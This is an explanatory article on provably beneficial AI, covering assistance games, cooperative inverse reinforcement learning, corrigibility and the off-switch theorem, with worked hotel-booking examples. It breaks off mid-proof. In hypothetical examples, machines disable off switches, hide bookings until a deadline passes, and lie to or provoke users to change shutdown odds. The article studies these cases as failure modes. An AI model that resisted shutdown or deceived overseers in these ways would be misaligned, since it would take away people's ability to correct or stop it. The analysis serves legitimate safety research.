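# Provably beneficial AI and its dependence on a correct model of humans

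## The proposal: machines that are uncertain about what people want

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that aims to design machines to pursue what people want without ever having a complete statement of what that is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the idea to general readers in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in June 2016, and worked out the mathematics with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Their models are games in which a machine does not know a person's goals and learns them from what the person does. The four proved that, under stated assumptions, such a machine does better by letting the person overrule it, even when the person wants to switch it off.

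### The trouble with a fixed objective

AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, where an intelligent agent picks the actions most likely to achieve its objectives. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the engineering version of this idea the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theorists who minimise a cost function and economists who maximise welfare follow the same scheme. It works well for chess, where the rules define winning. Russell argues that outside such settings, people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly.

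Suppose a traveller tells a hotel-booking program to find the lowest price, and it books a non-refundable dormitory bunk ninety minutes from her conference. The program did what she asked, but she left out nearly everything she cares about because she took it for granted. An AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Russell's present-day example is social media, where he says that software built to maximise clicks learns to make users more predictable. He supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is more an illustration than a finding. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the general warning in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop should first make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire."

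A wrong objective would matter less if people could always stop the machine and rewrite it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined stopping machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine that has been shut down achieves nothing, so a machine built to maximise a fixed objective has a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever the objective is. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it could improve its odds of success by disabling its off switch. The same argument applies to the hotel assistant. If the program can predict that the traveller will cancel the bunk, it scores better by hiding the booking from her until the cancellation deadline has passed.

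### Three principles

Russell's remedy is to stop handing the machine a finished objective. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, builds the alternative on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

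Under the first principle, the machine has no purpose of its own, not even self-protection. It also doesn't have to copy human desires. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee but not want any itself. The second principle changes the argument about the off switch. If a person presses the switch to stop something she would dislike, being switched off serves the machine's aim of satisfying her preferences. The third principle covers all human behavior, including making bookings, complaining and reaching for the switch.

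In 2016 Russell used "values" for what he later called "preferences". Under either name, the models need a number for how good each outcome is, not just a ranking of outcomes, because the machine has to average over the possibilities it cannot rule out.

In the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) uses the example of a coffee robot to argue that a machine this uncertain can still act. A request for coffee is evidence that coffee is worth more to the person than the machine would otherwise have assumed. The machine can stay ignorant about everything else, provided it leaves everything else as it found it. Similarly, "book me a room in Lyon" raises the machine's estimate of how much the traveller values a room in Lyon, but gives it no reason to empty the traveller's savings account to get one.

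### The vocabulary, worked through on a hotel booking

A *reward function* is a rule that scores actions by how good they are for the human. Suppose the assistant rates every hotel from 0 to 10 on cheapness and on closeness to the conference, and that the traveller's reward is

θ × cheapness + (1 − θ) × closeness.

The number θ, called the *reward parameter*, determines which rule is the true one. Only the traveller knows θ, in the limited sense that she acts on it but could not type it in. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, compares this kind of knowledge to the way people tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to state the acoustic rule.

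The *reward space* Θ is the set of parameters the machine treats as possible. In this example it has two: 0.75, for a traveller who cares mostly about price, and 0.25, for one who cares mostly about location. The machine's *prior* is the probability it gives each parameter before it has seen her do anything, here 50%. Of the two hotels, the Ring Road scores 9 for cheapness and 3 for closeness, and the Central scores 3 and 9. If θ is 0.75, the Ring Road is worth 7.5 to her and the Central 4.5. If θ is 0.25, the values swap.

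Real bookings take several steps, during which rooms sell out and prices change. The standard way to describe such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that affects what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden, as θ is from the assistant, so the agent acts on probabilities for the hidden part and revises them as observations come in.

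Uncertainty about the reward changes a machine's behaviour only if a person can still tell it something about that reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall the well-known fact that if an agent in a Markov decision process can learn nothing more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as it would with the average of all the candidates. If a third hotel scores 6.5 on both counts, the assistant books it, because the first two are each worth 6 on average. An assistant that was certain θ was 0.5 would do the same. If the assistant can ask the traveller first and she answers truthfully, it can book whichever hotel she likes best and score 7.5. Asking gains it a full point, but the assistant that is certain of 0.5 would never ask.

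Most of the time she tells it something simply by choosing. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell helped to found around 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour; ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from rewards to behaviour. The inference needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function behaves. The crudest one is that she always picks the best option. People misclick, hurry and misjudge, so researchers more often assume that she is *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann rational:

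P(action a in state s, given θ) ∝ exp( Q(s, a; θ) / β )

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and chooses well from then on. For a single booking, it is the hotel's score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's exponential is divided by the sum of all the exponentials to make the probabilities add up to one. The noise level β measures how erratic she is. At 0 she chooses perfectly, and as β grows without limit her choices become random. (Some authors use the inverse, so that a large number means a careful chooser.) When her only choice is whether to allow or stop an action worth U, with stopping worth 0, she allows it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). Under this formula, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it as only a very simple kind of human error, chosen because actual decision-making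 is hard to model.

On her last trip, when only the Ring Road and the Central had rooms, the traveller chose for herself and took the Ring Road. The machine learns from this by *Bayesian updating*. It multiplies the prior for each θ by the probability of her choice under that θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the *posterior*. With β at 1, a price-minded traveller picks the Ring Road about 95% of the time and a location-minded one about 5%, so the posterior for "price-minded" rises from 50% to 95%. With β at 3 it reaches only 73%, and a second identical booking takes it to 88%. With β at 0, one booking takes it to 100%, and no later booking can lower it. What the machine concludes from the same booking therefore depends on the β it assumed for her beforehand.

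In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward by observing her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes her a player in a game with the machine, which Russell later called an *assistance game*. The human H and the machine R (the papers say "robot") both receive H's reward, but only H knows its parameters θ. This gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to ask. A traveller who knows the assistant is learning might spend a minute rejecting three expensive hotels to show that she wants a cheaper one, which she would have no reason to do if the assistant weren't learning from her choices.

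### Corrigibility

The worry about off switches had a literature of its own before the Berkeley papers. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, supplied the term that the field still uses. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentives to resist. They ask for at least four things:

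- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, which must be corrigible too.

Getting even a small part of this from a machine that maximises a fixed score proved difficult. The obvious patch is to score the machine on its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down if someone does. Suppose the hotel assistant gets 10 for carrying on and 4 for an obedient shutdown, and there is an even chance that the traveller will press the button. Leaving her alone gives an average score of 7. If a lie lowers the assistant's task score by 1 point but cuts the chance of a press to one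 in ten, the average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the assistant lies. If the score for shutdown is raised to 16, the assistant does better by provoking her into pressing. Provoking her until the chance of a press is nine in ten, again with a task score lowered by 1 point, gives an average of 15.3, against 13 for leaving her alone. Soares and colleagues proved both failures in general form. Only a careful balance of the two scores avoids them, and that leaves the machine indifferent to the button.

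They also doubted, before the Berkeley group had published its models, that uncertainty about the objective would help. Their example is a machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The machine is uncertain only about the details. The mistake is in the programmers' rule for finding out what is good, and nothing the machine learns can change that rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer in the off-switch paper that their machine treats a press of the button as evidence that its own estimate is wrong. This distinguishes it from a machine that merely tolerates a button, but it meets the objection only if the machine's range of possible goals and its way of reading people allow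 for the mistake it is actually making.

"The Off-Switch Game" uses "corrigible" more narrowly, for agents that allow people to switch them off. A result about off switches therefore does not by itself cover deception, broken safeguards or successor systems.

### Theorems and their premises about people

A theorem about a mathematical model has the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows". For example, the angles of a triangle on a plane add up to 180 degrees, but a triangle drawn on a globe, from the North Pole to two points a quarter of the equator apart, has three right angles because the globe's surface is curved. When a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it. If a premise is only nearly true, a further proof is needed to show that the conclusion is nearly true.

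Russell acknowledged from the start that his claim that machines could be "provably beneficial" rested on assumptions that were "reasonable (if not strictly true)". In *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides that predate the 2019 set of the same title, he planned to move the theory gradually towards reality. He also acknowledged that people are far from the model. He describes them as irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and short of computing power, and points out that the loser of a chess game usually didn't mean to lose. People also disagree with one another, so a machine that serves many of them has to weigh their preferences against each other, which is a separate problem from learning what one person wants. *Human Compatible* follows its chapter on provable benefit with one called "Complications: Us".

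For one person and one machine, the hopeful reading of the theorems needs all of the following:

- The traveller has settled preferences that a single θ can describe, and she acts as if she knows it.
- She chooses well by those preferences, or at least makes her worst mistakes least often.
- The machine perceives her decision correctly, and she has the information to decide. She has not approved a hotel that closed last week.
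- The true θ is somewhere in Θ. If what she needs is a step-free entrance, no mixture of price and location will express it.
- Her behaviour is enough to tell one θ from another. Cheap bookings may mean thrift, or an employer's spending limit.
- The machine's model of how she chooses, including its β, is the right one.
- The reward the machine ends up maximising leaves out nothing that she cares about and that its actions can affect.
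- Her decisions go on telling the machine things it does not know, even after a thousand bookings.

Researchers call a machine's model *misspecified* when the actual person, goal or surroundings differ from everything the model allows for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended the off-switch paper by naming the effects of misspecification as a subject for future work.

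## What the theorems on assistance games prove

The theorems on assistance games describe the best that a human and a machine can do together when only the human knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proved that finding the best pair of policies is a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that the machine needs to remember nothing about the past except its probabilities over θ. They also proved that a person who acts as if she were alone is not always the best teacher. These results hold for two players who have agreed beforehand how each will act.

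### The game

An assistance game is a list of six items, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩. For the hotel assistant they would be:

- S is the set of states of the world, which both players can see, such as the rooms still free and their prices.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the machine. She can accept or reject a hotel, and the machine can suggest one, book one or wait.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. Rooms sell out while the two of them deliberate.
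- Θ is the reward space, and r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that goes to both players.
- P₀ is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it, and it supplies the machine's prior.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. θ stays fixed for the whole game, and only the human sees it. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the reward. Each player's policy may depend on everything that player has seen so far. The value of a pair of policies is the total discounted reward it earns on average over P₀, and an optimal pair has the highest value. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, so optimal players teach or ask questions only when they expect doing so to earn more reward later.

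### One planner instead of two players

Planning for teammates who know different things is usually very hard, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and the standard algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to simplify the problem.

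A hypothetical coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step it gives the machine an action and gives the human a *decision rule*, which lists what to do under every possible θ, such as "if you care mostly about price, reject the Central; if you care mostly about location, accept it." The human looks up her own θ in the list, so the coordinator never has to know it. The coordinator is a single agent in a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden part is θ. If the world has 1,000 states and Θ has two members, the process has 2,000 states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

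It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior. In the earlier example, two cheap bookings brought the assistant to 88% confidence that the traveller was price-minded. If a different history also leaves it at 88%, with the same rooms on offer, it can act in the same way and doesn't need to remember the history.

The paper also covers the case where the human first demonstrates and the machine then works alone. Like the hotel assistant when it cannot ask, the machine should act on the average θ under its posterior. If it learns from a demonstration only that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely, that average is 1/6.

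### When showing differs from teaching

Suppose a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine observes her choice, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

If θ = 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A machine that expects her to act this way infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, the same machine infers that she is indifferent, since an expert acting alone would do this only at θ = 0.5. It then makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making one of each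 loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the machine's.

She should therefore make one of each whenever 51 beats both the 92 × (1 − θ) she gets from staples alone and the 92 × θ she gets from paperclips alone. This gives the range that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report, from θ = 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. Outside it, teaching and showing lead her to the same choice. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it makes a good deal of difference but only to the few people whose θ falls in that range.

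The theorem proves only that in some games, if the machine assumes it is watching an expert act alone, the human does best by acting differently. A simulation suggested that such games are common. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to earn reward from a random starting point. When the human behaved as an expert, it went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. When it behaved as a teacher, it also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher did better on every measure, whether the reward had three components or ten. The simulated human was an algorithm that knew how the robot would learn.

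### What the optimal pair takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish the optimal pair from a solution to the game. The optimal pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and the researchers call programming both players to follow such a plan "clearly infeasible in reality".

Even two perfectly rational players need some way to settle on the same plan. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person with a red and a blue button who wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The red button can stand for the red object or the blue one, and either convention works if both players use it. If they use different conventions, the robot always brings the wrong object, although each player is following half of an optimal pair of strategies.

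The theorems also take the prior P₀ as given, so they do not cover what happens when it is wrong. An optimal pair is best only on average, and the reduction does not guarantee any particular person a minimum outcome. Suppose a booking is worth 1 point to 999 travellers in 1,000 and −100 points to the other, who has no chance to speak first. The average is about 0.9, so the optimal machine makes the booking.

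### Computing the optimal pair

The coordinator's problem is smaller than the general one but still large, because the coordinator chooses among decision rules. Suppose a kitchen has two ingredients and six possible recipes, and each player can prepare either ingredient or wait. A decision rule for the human assigns one of these three actions to each recipe, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Combined with the machine's three actions, they give the coordinator 2,187 options at every step.

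Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the 2,187 back to three. The human knows θ, so once the planner has fixed how the machine will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly. The planner then only has to search over the machine's actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds the optimal policy. They tested the method on a cooking game where both players score 1 if they make the dish the human wants. With two ingredients, the older exact method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 for three, and ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.1 seconds for three recipes and 0.3 for six. With an approximate solver it handled seven ingredients, and one of the games had about 10¹⁰ states.

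In these games the world could be large, but the machine chose among only a handful of possible goals. Malik and colleagues wrote that they were "still far" from value alignment in the real world, and Fisac and colleagues pointed out that even the reduced problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals by computing an approximate best reply to a fixed model of the human instead of an optimal pair of strategies.

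*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives the first learning algorithms for these games with a proof of efficiency. It studies a game of many short rounds. In each round the human gets a new θ and acts once, the machine replies once, and both see the score. Over enough rounds, the algorithms are guaranteed to earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

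The guarantee requires both players to run suitable algorithms. The machine's algorithm can be fairly generic, but the human's recomputes a joint plan every round from all her earlier θs, which real travellers don't do in their heads. The machine also sees its score after each round, which is much more feedback than the hotel assistant gets if the traveller never tells it how her stay went. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case the 2016 paper defined, a long interaction under one fixed θ.

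### When the person does not play her half

Fisac and colleagues calculated success rates in cooking games for noisily rational humans, who choose more carefully as β, the inverse of the noise level, increases. With four recipes and a β of 5, a human who teaches and a machine that expects teaching make the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a human who acts as if alone and a machine that expects this. At a β of 1, the figures fall to 29% and 24%. The comparison changes both players at once, so it cannot show which of them is responsible for the gain.

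Malik and colleagues separated the two. They trained machines for four kinds of simulated human and paired each machine with all four, in games with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| Actual human | Machine trained for a perfect teacher | Trained for a noisy teacher | Trained for a perfect loner | Trained for a noisy loner |
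|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisily rational | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone, perfectly rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts as if alone, noisily rational | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the difference in success rates comes from the human. Averaged over the four humans, three of the machines succeed 76% or 77% of the time, including one trained for a person who doesn't teach at all. Differences of a few points are probably noise, since the machine trained for the perfect loner should do best with her, yet it scored 70% and a machine trained for a teacher scored 74%.

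It is less clear how real people behave. Malik and colleagues ran what they call a "very preliminary" pilot with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. They told each participant which machine was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer". The student machine did clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both.

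Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she acts to teach. A literal machine reads her actions as those of a literal person, and a pedagogic machine reads them as teaching. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the two machines, and U for the value a pair earns. Then in any game where the two players share a payoff,

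U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best reply to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better against H₁.
- H₁ is a change of policy that does at least as well as H₀ against R₀. This is all that the proof asks of the human, so she may be irrational in other ways.
- R₀ is the best reply to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better against H₀.

A machine that expects teaching from a person who is acting without trying to teach therefore never does better than a literal machine with a person who is trying to teach. In the office-supplies game, the mistake happens to do no harm because the expert-trained machine already responds correctly to a teacher. The ranking assumes that each machine is a best reply to how its kind of person actually behaves.

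To test it on people, Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which sixty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half of the design, people were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they were also paid for the points a learner would score after watching them. Each machine then had to guess the reward function from what people did.

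As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic machine with literal people did significantly worse than the literal machine with people who were teaching. But the literal machine also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic machine when people were trying to teach. In simulations, where the humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic machine did better. Milli and Dragan had taken that model from cognitive science, with settings earlier researchers had chosen to match these same demonstrations.

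One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic machine would still have been ahead at 90%. Milli and Dragan attributed the rest to departures from the model that they could not identify.

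Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic machine a blend of the two models, which predicted the demonstrations much better but did not improve the machine's guesses about the reward. They proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, three observations come from people with one goal and six from people with another, but the machine's prior treats the two goals as equally common. With a model that matches exactly how often each group behaves in each way, the machine assigns the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125. With a model that is wrong about the larger group, the joint probability is 0.148, because the model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior.

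Milli and Dragan concluded that the literal machine may be the safer choice. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply with a case in which a person cannot correct it. A human and a robot are finishing a structure of blocks. Each has one block left to place, and the human moves first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants A and the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident that she wants B. If she places her block at the side, which fits either shape, the literal robot puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot puts its block at the side. It builds B whatever she does, even if it assumes that she is more rational. A robot that expects her to teach it would take a block at the side to mean A, because a person who wanted B would have placed her block on top to show it.

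Lazarski and Fisac also describe a class of games they call action-separable, in which every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by signalling. In these games, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair, and a computer can find it about as quickly as if the robot knew the goal.

Their payoffs are +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that a person wants B, and 90% of people do. The literal robot always builds B and averages 1.8 points out of a possible 2. The robot that expects teaching averages 2 with people who teach but 1.1 with people who don't, because half of those who want B happen to put their block at the side and mislead it. It does better than the literal robot only if more than about 78% of people teach. However, the literal robot fails everyone who wants A, whatever they do. With the other robot, a person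 who wants B and gets the wrong shape could have avoided this by placing her block on top. Lazarski and Fisac care more that such a move exists, while Milli and Dragan rank the robots only by average payoff. Lazarski and Fisac did their calculations for ideal players and tested no human participants.

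## The off-switch theorem, step by step

The assistance games described so far have no off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added one and reduced the game to a single decision, which the machine makes and a person may overrule. They proved in a few lines that, by its own estimate, the machine never does worse by letting a rational person overrule it, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

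### The game

The machine has one action in mind, such as booking a particular hotel. Let U be the value of that action to the person, with doing nothing counted as 0. She knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over U, and its aim is to make her payoff as high as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once, and so does booking the room while she is asleep.
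- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, which means that it tells her what it would like to do and waits. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Both players receive the same payoff:

| The machine's choice | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, of situations that might involve many people, many machines, deception or physical force. They expect its main lesson to hold in those situations, but their proofs cover only this game.

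### The incentive to defer

Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her, and E for an average over the machine's beliefs about U. If the machine defers, it gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she doesn't, which averages E[π(U)U]. Acting at once averages E[U], and switching off gives 0. The incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

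Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the machine defers. If Δ is negative, the machine bypasses her when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity is

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] ).

The advantage of deferring over acting at once is E[−U(1 − π(U))], the expected harm she prevents by stopping bad actions minus the expected good she prevents by stopping good ones. The advantage of deferring over switching off is E[Uπ(U)], the expected gain or loss to her from the actions she allows.

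Both expressions depend on how her decision relates to U. Suppose she presses the switch at random, so that π is a constant p. Deferring is then worth pE[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so never exceeds the larger of the two. The machine therefore gains nothing by deferring, however uncertain it is about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this is why Soares and colleagues could make a machine indifferent to its button but could not give it a reason to want the button kept.

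### Theorem 1: a person who never errs

A rational person, in this game, lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Putting that policy into the two expressions gives

- E[−U(1 − π(U))] = Pr(U < 0) × the average harm when U is negative
- E[Uπ(U)] = Pr(U > 0) × the average benefit when U is positive.

Neither can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, cannot be either. If the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both are greater than zero and so is Δ. Deferring is then the machine's single best choice. These two results make up Theorem 1. The machine also has no reason to switch itself off out of excessive caution, because proposing the action and waiting is at least as good.

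When a rational person decides, deferring yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, so the machine always gets the better of its two alternatives. The result therefore holds whatever the machine believes about U. Its beliefs affect how much it expects to gain by deferring, but they cannot make it expect a loss.

### The hotel example

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the theorem with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant believes that U is equally likely to take any value from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average, so an assistant that cannot ask will book, although it thinks there is a 40% chance that its owner will be worse off.

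If the assistant asks her, she has a 60% chance of saying yes, in which case U lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. If she says no, the payoff is 0. The expected payoff of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. Theorem 1 gives the same figure, since a 40% chance of preventing an average harm of 20 is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, moves the range to between −10 and 90, so the assistant is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive Δ is only 0.5. Both ranges are 100 points wide, but she is now a quarter as likely to veto the booking, and each veto prevents a quarter as much harm on average, so Δ is a sixteenth of what it was. If the range ran from −1 to 99, Δ would be 0.005.

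The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but sets no minimum for its size. Suppose answering a question takes attention that the traveller values at one point. An assistant that believes the range is −40 to 60 should still ask her, but one that believes it is −10 to 90 should book without asking.

Asking also helps when the expected value of booking is negative. If the range ran from −60 to 40, booking would be worth −10 on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask wouldn't book. Asking would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because she might say yes to a hotel that the assistant would otherwise have passed over.

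### The link to free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose among several options and can first find out, without giving anything up, which of several possibilities is true. By Good's theorem, she cannot expect to do worse by finding out first. She could ignore what she learns and choose what she would have chosen anyway, with the same expected value as if she had not found out. If what she learns makes another option look better, she can switch.

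In the hotel example, the assistant learns from the owner's answer whether U is above or below zero. Booking is worth 30 on average after a yes and −20 after a no, so the assistant books only after a yes.

Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes a learner that maximises expected utility, is certain to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and can learn without changing its options or anyone's preferences. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Designers may prefer machines that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities when data are scarce, and both kinds can have reason to refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, and Neth adds that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which a machine that maximises expected utility should decline to learn. The machine's proposal might also change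 what the person wants.

Most of these doubts weaken the analogy more than they weaken Theorem 1. In the game, the machine carries out the person's decision without revising its beliefs and choosing again. Deferring to a rational person gives the better of U and 0 whatever U is, so a machine that cares mainly about the worst case loses nothing by deferring. Neth's doubts matter more when the person's answer is an imperfect guide to U, or when the machine treats that answer as one piece of evidence and then decides for itself. The worry about changing the person's preferences applies even in the original game, because the proof assumes that U is fixed before the machine speaks.

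### Corollary 1: a machine that is certain

Suppose the machine is sure of the exact value of U. Then there is nothing to average over, and the definition of Δ gives

- Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive
- Δ = Uπ(U) if U is negative.

Neither can be greater than zero. If the machine knows that the hotel is worth 10 to her, and she says yes to such hotels 95% of the time, Δ is −0.5, so the machine books without asking. Deferring is among its best choices only if she is certain to decide correctly, and even then it merely ties with acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Corollary 1: for a machine that is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the person is rational. (Their proof attaches the two expressions to the wrong signs of U, but the corollary is correct.)

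Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine that knows exactly what its user wants may still need an off switch, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. For example, it could book a hotel that she knows has flooded.

They also give a case where disabling the switch looks right. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to understand a problem with its driving even after noticing one, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

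*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a model where the person sends the machine a message and the machine estimates her utilities from it. If she is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If she is not, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. The paper advises against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

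These results concern one reason to accept shutdown, the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants. In the game, the person cares whether the hotel gets booked but not who decides. If she also disliked being overruled, even a machine that was certain whether she wanted the hotel would have a reason to leave the switch working.

### Theorem 2: a noisy person and a normal belief

In most cases, the person sometimes errs and the machine has some doubt about U. To study these cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They also assume that the person is noisily rational, with π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

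The proof uses a property of normal distributions. For any smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)],

where f′ is the slope of f. This follows from integration by parts. If f is π, the left-hand side is the value of deferring, so deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises as the action gets better for her. The last step is to subtract the value of the best alternative, which depends on the sign of μ:

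- If μ is zero or positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she switches the machine off.
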